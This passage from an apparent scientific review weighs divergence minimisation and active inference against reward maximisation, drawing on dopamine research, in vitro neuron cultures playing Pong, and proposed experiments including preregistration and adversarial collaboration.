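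The rats' behaviour would fit KL control if dopamine lowered c, the penalty for departing from the default policy. An animal with a higher c stays closer to its default, so its choices would look random if its default were to press every lever equally often, or stubborn if it had a strong habit. Reinforcement learning models have a similar parameter for how consistently an agent picks the best option, so this result supports a role for dopamine in choice but not divergence minimisation in particular.

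### Errors about things other than reward

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys preferred symbols that told them how much water was coming, although knowing did not change the amount. The dopamine neurons that fired more for a signal of a large drink also fired more for a signal that information was coming. This matches the monkeys' choices, so it is just as hard to reconcile with minimising divergence from an even target over symbols and drinks.

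When rats expected one flavour of milk, Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues (2017) sometimes gave them another that they liked just as much. The reward prediction error should have been zero, but dopamine neurons responded to the switch. Suppose a rat's preferred distribution is half chocolate and half vanilla, but it has had chocolate 95% of the time. On a divergence account, vanilla is then worth ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30 and chocolate ln(0.5/0.95) = −0.64, so the account correctly predicts a response. But the neurons may signal only that the flavour was unexpected, whether or not the rat wanted variety. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to show that the rat will work for the rarer flavour.

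Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) showed that dopamine can also teach associations that involve no reward. They used blocking again, but followed the signals with another neutral event instead of food. Activating dopamine neurons when this event began made rats learn that the added signal predicted it. After the event had come to predict food, the rats went to the food port when they heard the added signal, and did so less once the food had lost its appeal. They had apparently learned which event follows which, not just that a signal was good. Any agent that plans needs such knowledge, including one that maximises reward.

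A newer finding bears more directly on KL control. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to move left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, signalled how unexpected the mouse's own movement was, regardless of the movement's value. Manipulating this signal showed that it strengthened whatever link between sound and movement the mouse had been repeating. The signal by itself could not teach the mice to pursue reward, but it stabilised what they had learned from reward prediction errors.

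A default policy could form in this way. Suppose a mouse goes left after a certain sound half the time. If it goes left now, the action prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and correcting 10% of it raises the default probability of going left to 0.55. Repeated over many trials, this rule makes the default follow the frequency of past actions, as Piray and Daw assume when they model habits. Their theory also uses the KL divergence as a penalty for departing from the default, and the finding does not show that the mouse incurs such a penalty.

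Young songbirds practise to produce a song rather than to get food. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in young zebra finches as they practised. Dopamine rose when a bird sang a syllable closer to its eventual adult version than its recent attempts had been, and fell after a worse attempt. It also predicted how the song would change. The young bird evidently compares its singing with something like a target. But Kasdin and colleagues judged each attempt against the song the bird ended up singing, and closeness to one ideal song fits a set point better than a preferred distribution of songs.

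### Cultures that separate two sources

Cultured neurons have no body and no evolved need for rewards such as juice, so researchers can control nearly all their input. *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) tested whether cultures of rat cortical neurons infer the causes of their inputs. Isomura, Friston and two colleagues then used this approach to test predictions of the free-energy principle in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023).

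The task resembles listening to two people talking at once. Every second, a computer switched each of two hidden sources on or off at random, then delivered pulses through 32 electrodes. Half of the electrodes copied source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, while the other half did the reverse. When only source 1 was on, an average of 12 electrodes in the first group and four in the second gave a pulse. If a neuron responded to pulses from the first group and discounted those from the second, its activity could show when source 1 was on.

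During 100 sessions of stimulation, each lasting 256 seconds, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others to source 2, without any reward. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many changes in their connections, reduced this specialisation. In the 2018 study, Isomura and Friston also repeated their analysis of 23 cultures with randomised source sequences to check that the analysis had not created the apparent specialisation.

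In the 2023 study, the researchers fitted a simple network model to each culture's first ten sessions and used it to predict the other 90, assuming that connections would change to reduce free energy as directly as possible. The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session. Such predictions are difficult because each change in a connection alters the activity that causes the next change.

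The researchers estimated the connections by fitting the same kind of model to later recordings, rather than measuring them directly, so the 4% compares two sets of estimates from one framework. The predicted responses are better evidence because the electrodes recorded spikes directly. But every session repeated the same sequence of stimuli, so the test covered only later responses to familiar input.

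The learning rule that *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* derives from free energy is also familiar. It combines Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, with a homeostatic adjustment that keeps activity in check. The researchers argue that the free energy principle sets the balance between the two. To support that, they would need to show that this balance predicts the behaviour of real cultures better than alternative balances do.

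### Changing the cultures' excitability

In the same study's model, a neuron's firing threshold corresponds to its prior probability that a source is on. The researchers added bicuculline, which weakens inhibition and makes neurons fire more readily, to some cultures, and diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, to others. Both drugs made it harder for neurons to specialise in one source. The simulated network also learned poorly when the researchers changed its prior from the correct value of 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2.

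The drug experiments show that excitability affects this kind of learning, which recordings alone could not show. The link to priors is less direct, because the researchers did not derive bicuculline's prior of 0.8 from the dose. Many learning rules depend on a balance between activity and silence, and would also fail if neurons fired too much or too little. A more specific test would measure how much a drug shifts the threshold, convert that shift into a prior, and predict how much learning each culture loses.

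Even if they succeeded completely, these experiments would test only perception. The cultures could not choose actions, and nothing they did affected the next pulse. They could lower free energy only by improving their "beliefs" about the two sources, and the model contained no preferred outcomes. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish divergence minimisation from reward maximisation.

### Neurons that move a paddle

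Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip and connected the chip to a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. Eight electrodes delivered pulses to the neurons. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. Activity in one set of regions moved the paddle up, and activity in another set moved it down.

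The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to make their input less surprising, they should learn to avoid whatever leads to unpredictable stimulation, so the researchers gave different feedback for hits and misses.

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location | All eight electrodes together | Random electrodes |
| Voltage | 75 mV | 150 mV |
| Rate | 100 per second | 5 per second |
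| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a 4-second pause |
| Ball | Keeps going | Restarts in a random direction |

The main comparison covered 399 sessions of the game, 239 of them played by 20 living cultures. The controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a simulation that moved the paddle at random. Kagan and colleagues compared the average number of hits in a row during the first five minutes with the average during the last 15. Only the living cultures that received input improved, and in that later period they did better than every control.

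The t statistics were 6.15 for mouse cultures (101 sessions) and 10.44 for human cultures (138 sessions). These correspond to average improvements of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are moderate to large effects. But the t statistics treat every session as independent, although each culture played about 12. If all sessions from one culture showed the same improvement, the t statistics would fall to about 1.8 and 2.9. The true values probably lie between these extremes, so the human result looks more secure than the mouse one.

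Other details make the result less striking. Human cultures started out worse than the empty chips, so some of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. In the later period, they had more long rallies than the random simulation, but not significantly more than the empty chips. Mouse cultures had more long rallies than the empty chips, but did not miss significantly fewer serves. Learning did not reliably last from one day to the next. The researchers did not assign sessions at random or blind the experimenters to the conditions, although they blinded the final analysis where possible.

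### Was it the unpredictability?

A second set of 486 sessions varied the feedback. In the "silent" condition, a miss led to a pause without stimulation, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. In the "no-feedback" condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and carried on. Only cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over a session, but in the later period those in the silent condition outperformed those in the no-feedback condition.

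Kagan and colleagues infer from this that cultures learn more when the result of a miss is more unpredictable. But the feedback after a miss also had twice the voltage of the feedback after a hit and lasted 40 times as long. The researchers chose the higher voltage because it should force cells to fire whatever state they were in. The silent condition removed the burst after a hit as well as the random pulses after a miss. Because of these differences, the experiment can show that feedback matters but can't identify unpredictability as the cause. To isolate unpredictability, the experimenters could have delivered identical pulses after hits and misses, in a fixed order for one and a random order for the other.

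The team also measured the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after random stimulation, as they had predicted, but it rose more in the silent condition, where cultures learned less. They suggest that entropy inside a culture need not match the entropy of its input, and that minimising average surprise may be too simple an explanation of adaptive behaviour. They call their findings supportive but "not conclusive".

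Neurons might avoid stimulation of any kind for a simpler reason. In experiments published in 2001 and 2002, Shahaf and Marom stimulated cultures of rat neurons until a chosen group of cells responded, then stopped. The cultures gradually responded faster and more reliably. In *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017) reproduced this in simulated networks with one well-known rule. The connection from neuron A to neuron B strengthens if A fires up to 20 milliseconds before B, and weakens if A fires up to 20 milliseconds after B.

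Suppose neuron A receives the stimulation, and neuron B's firing switches it off. A fires, then B fires, and the stimulation ends before A can fire again. The learning rule strengthens the connection from A to B, so B fires sooner next time. If B's firing switches the stimulation on instead, A tends to fire after B, and the connection weakens. Either way, the network ends up with less stimulation, although it has no reward signal and makes no predictions. Of 20 simulated networks, 18 learned a task in which one group of cells had to fire while another stayed quiet. This success was partly superficial, because both groups raised their firing rates and took turns firing. The networks learned to separate the groups properly only after Sinapayen and colleagues suppressed bursts in which all the cells fired together.

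In the paddle game, a miss brought four seconds of strong pulses and a hit brought a tenth of a second of weaker ones, so a culture that avoided stimulation might learn to hit the ball. In the silent condition, a miss stopped all stimulation, so a culture that avoided stimulation should have learned to miss. Cultures in this condition still did better than those without feedback, so stimulation avoidance is unlikely to explain all the results.

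Kagan and colleagues also mention the possibility that rapid, regular pulses stabilise the connections that were just active, while random pulses disrupt them. The science blog The NESS (2022) gives a similar interpretation, that the neurons fired at random and predictable stimulation happened to reinforce that firing. If so, the pulses after a hit would work much like a reward.

### Unpredictable input and a broad target

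Even if later experiments showed that cultures avoid unpredictability itself, this would not support divergence minimisation with a broad target. Suppose each pulse can arrive at any of eight electrodes, and a culture's target gives each electrode the same probability. Pulses that always arrive at one electrode have a divergence of ln 8 = 2.08 nats from this target, while random pulses have a divergence of zero, so a culture with this target should learn to miss the ball in order to receive random pulses.

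A theorist could instead assign the culture a narrow preferred distribution, with a high probability for the pattern that follows a hit, but the culture would then behave like a reward maximiser. Nobody has measured a culture's preferences independently of the behaviour in question, and it has no evolutionary history in a dish that might suggest what they are. A system that avoided all random input would also stay in a dark room, so cultures that behaved this way would reveal little about animals that expect a varied world.

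Random stimulation does not always harm learning. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which simulated networks needed random background pulses to keep their activity stable while they learned to steer a virtual animal. Bakkum and colleagues later combined such pulses with patterned training to get living cultures to steer a virtual animal. Whether a network avoids random pulses may therefore depend on their strength and timing.

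### The dispute over the paddle experiment and later attempts

Much of the public argument has been about the word "sentience". *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 signatories, objects to the claim that a single layer of neurons displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. The original team reply in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they used the term in a technical sense from the free energy literature and meant it to be "deflationary". They concede that they left out earlier work their critics identified. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the results were "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

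The wording does not change whether the cultures improved. Earlier work, however, affects how much the free energy principle explains. According to Yaron and colleagues, DeMarse and colleagues had already connected cultures to a flight simulator, and the cultures learned to keep the aircraft stable. So researchers could train cultures through feedback well before anyone used unpredictability as the punishment.

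Later studies have mostly extended what cultures can do. Habibollahi and colleagues, using the same game, found that a culture's activity moved closer to *criticality*, a state between dying out and spreading uncontrollably, when it received information about the ball, but this was not enough for learning, which still required feedback. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) reports that the cultures learned faster than deep reinforcement learning algorithms when both had little training data. In preprints that Yaron and colleagues describe, Chen and colleagues trained cortical cultures to play "tit-for-tat" in simulated games, and Robbins and colleagues trained mouse brain organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of brain tissue, to balance a pole on a moving cart. How quickly a culture learns, or how hard a task it masters, does not show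 which objective drives the learning.

A system can improve at *Pong* without neurons. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory when embodied in a simulated game environment*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected the game to a lump of soft, water-filled plastic. Electrical stimulation indicated the ball's position, and the movement of charged particles through the gel positioned the paddle. The gel's accuracy also rose with practice (Popular Science, *A lifeless hydrogel blob can play Pong*). Strong and colleagues attribute this to a form of memory in the way the particles move. Their explanation does not involve a preferred distribution or a reward.

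## Experiments that would separate the accounts

Few researchers have set out to test active inference against its rivals. *Prediction in action*, a preprint review, lists six predictions as unique to active inference. For example, people should act on overoptimistic beliefs, and when their options are equally good, they should choose the most informative one. Other predictions concern the control of movement. The review finds only fragmentary support, mainly because most studies did not aim to compare the theories.

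None of the six predictions concerns the entropy of outcomes, so confirming them all would not show that anyone matches a preferred distribution. Some also seem less distinctive than the review suggests, since a reward maximiser with a bonus for information would also choose the more informative of two equally good options. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) suggests better situations to test. It works out when an active inference agent acts just like a reward maximiser, and predicts that the two will differ when several courses of action are equally rewarding or when observations are ambiguous.

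### A coin flip that costs five cents

Suppose an experimenter checks that a student likes biscuits and chocolates equally, and that the student cares which one they get. On another day, the student chooses once between a guaranteed biscuit and paying five cents for a coin flip that gives a biscuit or a chocolate. Both offers show pictures of both snacks with their chances underneath, so neither puts more snacks on the screen. The student isn't offered a guaranteed chocolate, because they could then pick a snack at random in their head and save the five cents.

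A strict reward maximiser never pays for the flip, but to a divergence minimiser it is worth 0.693 nats. The experimenter can convert this into money by separately asking students to choose between a biscuit plus some cash and a chocolate alone. If 75% take the biscuit when it comes with 50 cents, a divergence account implies that an extra dollar makes an outcome nine times as probable under the target, so the flip is worth up to 32 cents. At a price of five cents, divergence minimisers should buy it 64% of the time, and reward maximisers with noisy choices 47% of the time. With about 70 students, each choosing once, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

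Students might also pay because they enjoy suspense. The experimenter could check this by repeating the test with two equally unpleasant drinks, one of which the student has to taste. Suspense is probably less fun when both results are bad, but the flip is still worth 0.693 nats to a divergence minimiser. If students bought the flip no more often than expected from noise, or bought it for snacks but not for drinks, that would count against divergence minimisation.

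### Three screens

The constant, random and revealing screens would make a good experiment on attention, in which a person or monkey can look at only one screen at a time. Each screen shows one of two pictures for a second and then goes blank, so all three flicker equally. The revealing screen's picture depends on a simulated coin. In the first half of the experiment, the computer tosses the coin before every look. In the second half, it leaves the coin on the side whose picture the constant screen never shows, and the viewer soon learns which side that is.

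Looking at the screens brings no reward. *Active inference* (2019) argues that an active inference agent does not always need a reward function and treats reward as just one of the things it senses. Unlike a plain reward maximiser, such an agent can therefore prefer one of these screens to another.

| Account | Coin tossed before every look | Coin left as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | No preference | No preference |
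| Divergence minimisation, even target over pictures | Random or revealing | Random |
| Divergence minimisation, target linking pictures to the coin | Revealing | Revealing |
| Active inference, counting information but not noise | Revealing | No preference |

The second half prevents a defender of divergence minimisation from switching targets after seeing the results of the first. If viewers prefer the revealing screen at first, a defender can say that their target links pictures to the coin. But viewers with that target should keep watching the revealing screen after the coin stops changing, because its divergence is then 0.70 nats, compared with 2.31 for the random screen, assuming the 99% link from the earlier example. If viewers instead lose interest in all three screens, neither version of divergence minimisation fits.

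Boredom is the main confound, because someone tired of one picture would also turn to the random screen. An uneven target would help separate boredom from divergence minimisation. Suppose viewers who can call up either picture with a button choose the first one 80% of the time. The experimenter offers them three random screens, which show the first picture 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. A viewer who just likes the first picture should watch the 100% screen, and one who just wants variety should watch the 50% screen. A divergence minimiser with an 80–20 target should prefer the 80% screen, which has zero divergence, while the other two each have 0.223 nats.

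### One target in two environments

In *Predict this*, Samara (2026) warns that researchers can refit a flexible model to each new result without testing it, and recommends models whose settings carry over from one task to another. An experimenter could follow this advice with a monkey that presses one of three buttons each morning for its only treat of the day. Over several months, the monkey chooses grape 50% of the time, banana 30% and nut 20%. The experimenter uses these percentages as the target distribution, then changes the banana button so that it delivers a grape half the time.

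| Account | Grape button | Banana button | Nut button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence minimisation over all mornings | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Divergence minimisation, scoring each button separately | 34% | 53% | 14% |
| Reward maximisation with noisy choices | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Habit of pressing certain buttons | 50% | 30% | 20% |

A monkey that minimises divergence over all mornings should double its use of the banana button to keep getting a banana 30% of the time. The extra grapes from that button let it press the grape button less. A noisy reward maximiser barely changes its behaviour, since the banana button now gives something only slightly better on average. Once the monkey had learned what the button does, distinguishing 20% from 46% would take about a month of mornings. The figures are rounded.

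However, a monkey that gets tired of grapes would also press the banana button more. The experimenter can test for this by checking whether the monkey avoids the treat it had the day before. A divergence minimiser with a target for single mornings has no reason to avoid yesterday's treat. If the monkey knows how the buttons work and still presses the grape button almost half the time, that is evidence against divergence minimisation, and the experimenter must not estimate a new target to make the theory fit.

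### Squeezing an animal's variability

A lizard that wants its temperature to vary should try to restore the variation if an experimenter removes it. Suppose an implant records a lizard's temperature for two weeks and finds a standard deviation of 1 degree around its daily pattern. For the next two weeks, the lizard lives in a chamber that keeps the same daily pattern but reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 degrees. The daily pattern is kept because the lizard might simply have a set point that is higher by day than by night.

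The lizard then moves to an enclosure with a resting place at the right temperature for the time of day. It has to push through a heavy door to reach warmer or cooler places. A lizard that defends a set point or a range should stay where it is, while a divergence minimiser should push through the door. If its target covers the whole month, its temperature should vary more than usual in the last two weeks, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees, to make up for the previous two.

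A lizard that stays put might just find the door too heavy. The experimenter can test this by measuring how hard it will push to correct a wrong average temperature. A standard deviation of 0.25 degrees gives a divergence of 0.918 nats, and an average that is off by 1.35 degrees with normal variation gives about the same. A lizard that pushes through the door to correct that average but not to restore the variation is not minimising divergence from the target the experimenter measured.

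The lizard might also go through the door to explore. A second group should therefore have the same doors, but leading to places at the same temperature as the resting place. If this group goes through just as often, the first group's behaviour is not evidence that lizards want their temperature to vary.

### Changing how often a flavour arrives

An experimenter could look for a neural signal that depends on both preference and frequency, as a divergence does. Rats would first choose freely between drops of chocolate and vanilla milk. Suppose they choose chocolate 80% of the time, which becomes the target. The experimenter would then deliver drops of the same size without giving the rats a choice, while recording neurons that respond to the milk. Chocolate would make up 80% of the drops in one period and 20% in another.

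The target must favour one flavour, for example 80–20. With an even target, ln τ is the same for both flavours, so a neuron tracking ln τ − ln p would look just like one tracking surprise. The table treats ln τ as the reward for each flavour.

| Signal | Chocolate when common (80%) | Vanilla when rare (20%) | Chocolate when rare (20%) | Vanilla when common (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, ln τ − ln p | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
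| Surprise, −ln p | 0.22 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Reward prediction error | 0.28 | −1.11 | 1.11 | −0.28 |

Adaptation is the main confound, but the period with 80% chocolate separates it from divergence tracking. The rats are then already getting the mixture they prefer, so a neuron tracking the divergence should respond equally to both flavours, while an adapting neuron should respond more to the rare vanilla than to chocolate.

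If such neurons exist, the next step is to silence them while chocolate is scarce and the rats can press a lever to get more. If the neurons' signal drives matching, rats should stop making up the shortage when the neurons are silenced, but still prefer two drops to one. If they stop doing both, that would suggest that the neurons signal reward in general. If they make up the shortage as usual, this behaviour does not depend on these neurons, although the rats might still be minimising divergence by some other means.

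*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for comparing two theories of consciousness. Workspace theory holds that the brain becomes conscious of information by broadcasting it widely, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. The researchers will record neurons in monkeys and mice, then stimulate the prefrontal cortex in monkeys and silence it in mice. They plan to collect data until one hypothesis makes the results at least ten times as probable as the other does. This rule lets the absence of an effect count as evidence, and a test for a new kind of neural signal would need a rule that does the same.

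### Fixing the target in advance

A theorist could still explain away a failure in any of these experiments by changing the target. If the lizard stayed at its resting place, perhaps its target covered a year rather than a month. If students ignored the coin, perhaps their target specified only "a snack". Samara proposes that researchers who explain behaviour through prediction state five things for each study: what the brain predicts and over what period, how they will measure error, which kind of uncertainty matters, how the error is reduced, and at least one result that would favour a rival explanation. Samara gives the last item the most weight.

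For divergence minimisation, researchers would need to specify:

- which outcomes count as different
- the period that the distribution covers
- the target probabilities and how they measured them
- whether the target links outcomes to hidden facts
- the order of the two distributions in the divergence
- how the agent turns divergences into choices

Simulating an experiment helps because the program cannot run until researchers have specified these details. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated results for three theories of consciousness alongside the experimental design. Participants will judge distances, areas and movement around the blind spot, where the eye has no receptors. Integrated information theory predicts that space there will seem distorted, while active inference predicts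 judgements that are less consistent but no more biased. Researchers testing divergence minimisation should also simulate choices under each account and check, before anyone takes part, that model fitting identifies the account that generated them.

Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) preregistered their predictions in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, for an experiment in which a moving pattern makes a face vanish from a person's awareness. In some trials, the person then looks towards the face. In others, they keep their eyes still while the computer moves the display to reproduce what an eye movement would have shown them. The researchers use active inference to predict, with high confidence, that the face will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. They say that finding no difference would be strong evidence against their theory. Two laboratories were collecting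 data in December 2025, each with its own analysis.

This test poses a real risk for active inference, but less for its two rivals. Both predict either the same result or no difference, with low or medium confidence, so a faster reappearance would contradict none of the three theories. Supporters of active inference could also partly reinterpret a failure, because they count attention and arousal as forms of active inference, and both can occur while the eyes are still. A test of divergence minimisation would be stronger if the rivals made firm predictions that did not overlap, as they do for the monkey's buttons.

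### Asking opponents to design the test

Researchers who write both the prediction and the analysis may still favour their own theory without noticing. In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and on what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman started the practice in 2001. It rarely converts the participants, and Kahneman remarks in *Adversarial Collaboration* that "People don't change their minds." Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* reports that he thought everyone else might, though.

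The largest example in neuroscience so far is Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects and letters while the teams recorded their brain activity with one of three methods. The teams refined their analysis on a third of the participants and tested it on the rest. An important prediction of each theory failed. The posterior cortex did not show the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory requires, and the prefrontal cortex did not show the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when a picture disappeared.

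Gibbons and colleagues later wrote in their protocol that a burst at the end of a picture is "not a direct prediction" of workspace theory, because it should occur only if the viewer is aware that the picture has ended. Ferrante and colleagues had argued that the change to a blank screen was a clear change in what people experienced. The revision may be reasonable, and the agreement did not prevent it, but anyone can compare it with the earlier prediction and see that it came after the failure. A change to a registered target would be just as visible.

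A collaboration on divergence minimisation could include active inference researchers, economists who study deliberate randomising, and physiologists who study set points. They might begin by agreeing on what each theory claims, as supporters of three theories of consciousness do in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025). A wider group could also help with the design. The Transmitter's *A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing* describes how more than 50 scientists jointly identified the data the field was missing and helped to analyse pilot recordings from the Allen Institute.

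The groups should also divide the work so that nobody can adjust the target to fit the result. In the experiment with the monkey and three buttons, one laboratory could estimate the target and publish it, and each side could then register the percentages it expects. A second laboratory, with no stake in the outcome, would change what the banana button delivers only after those predictions were registered.
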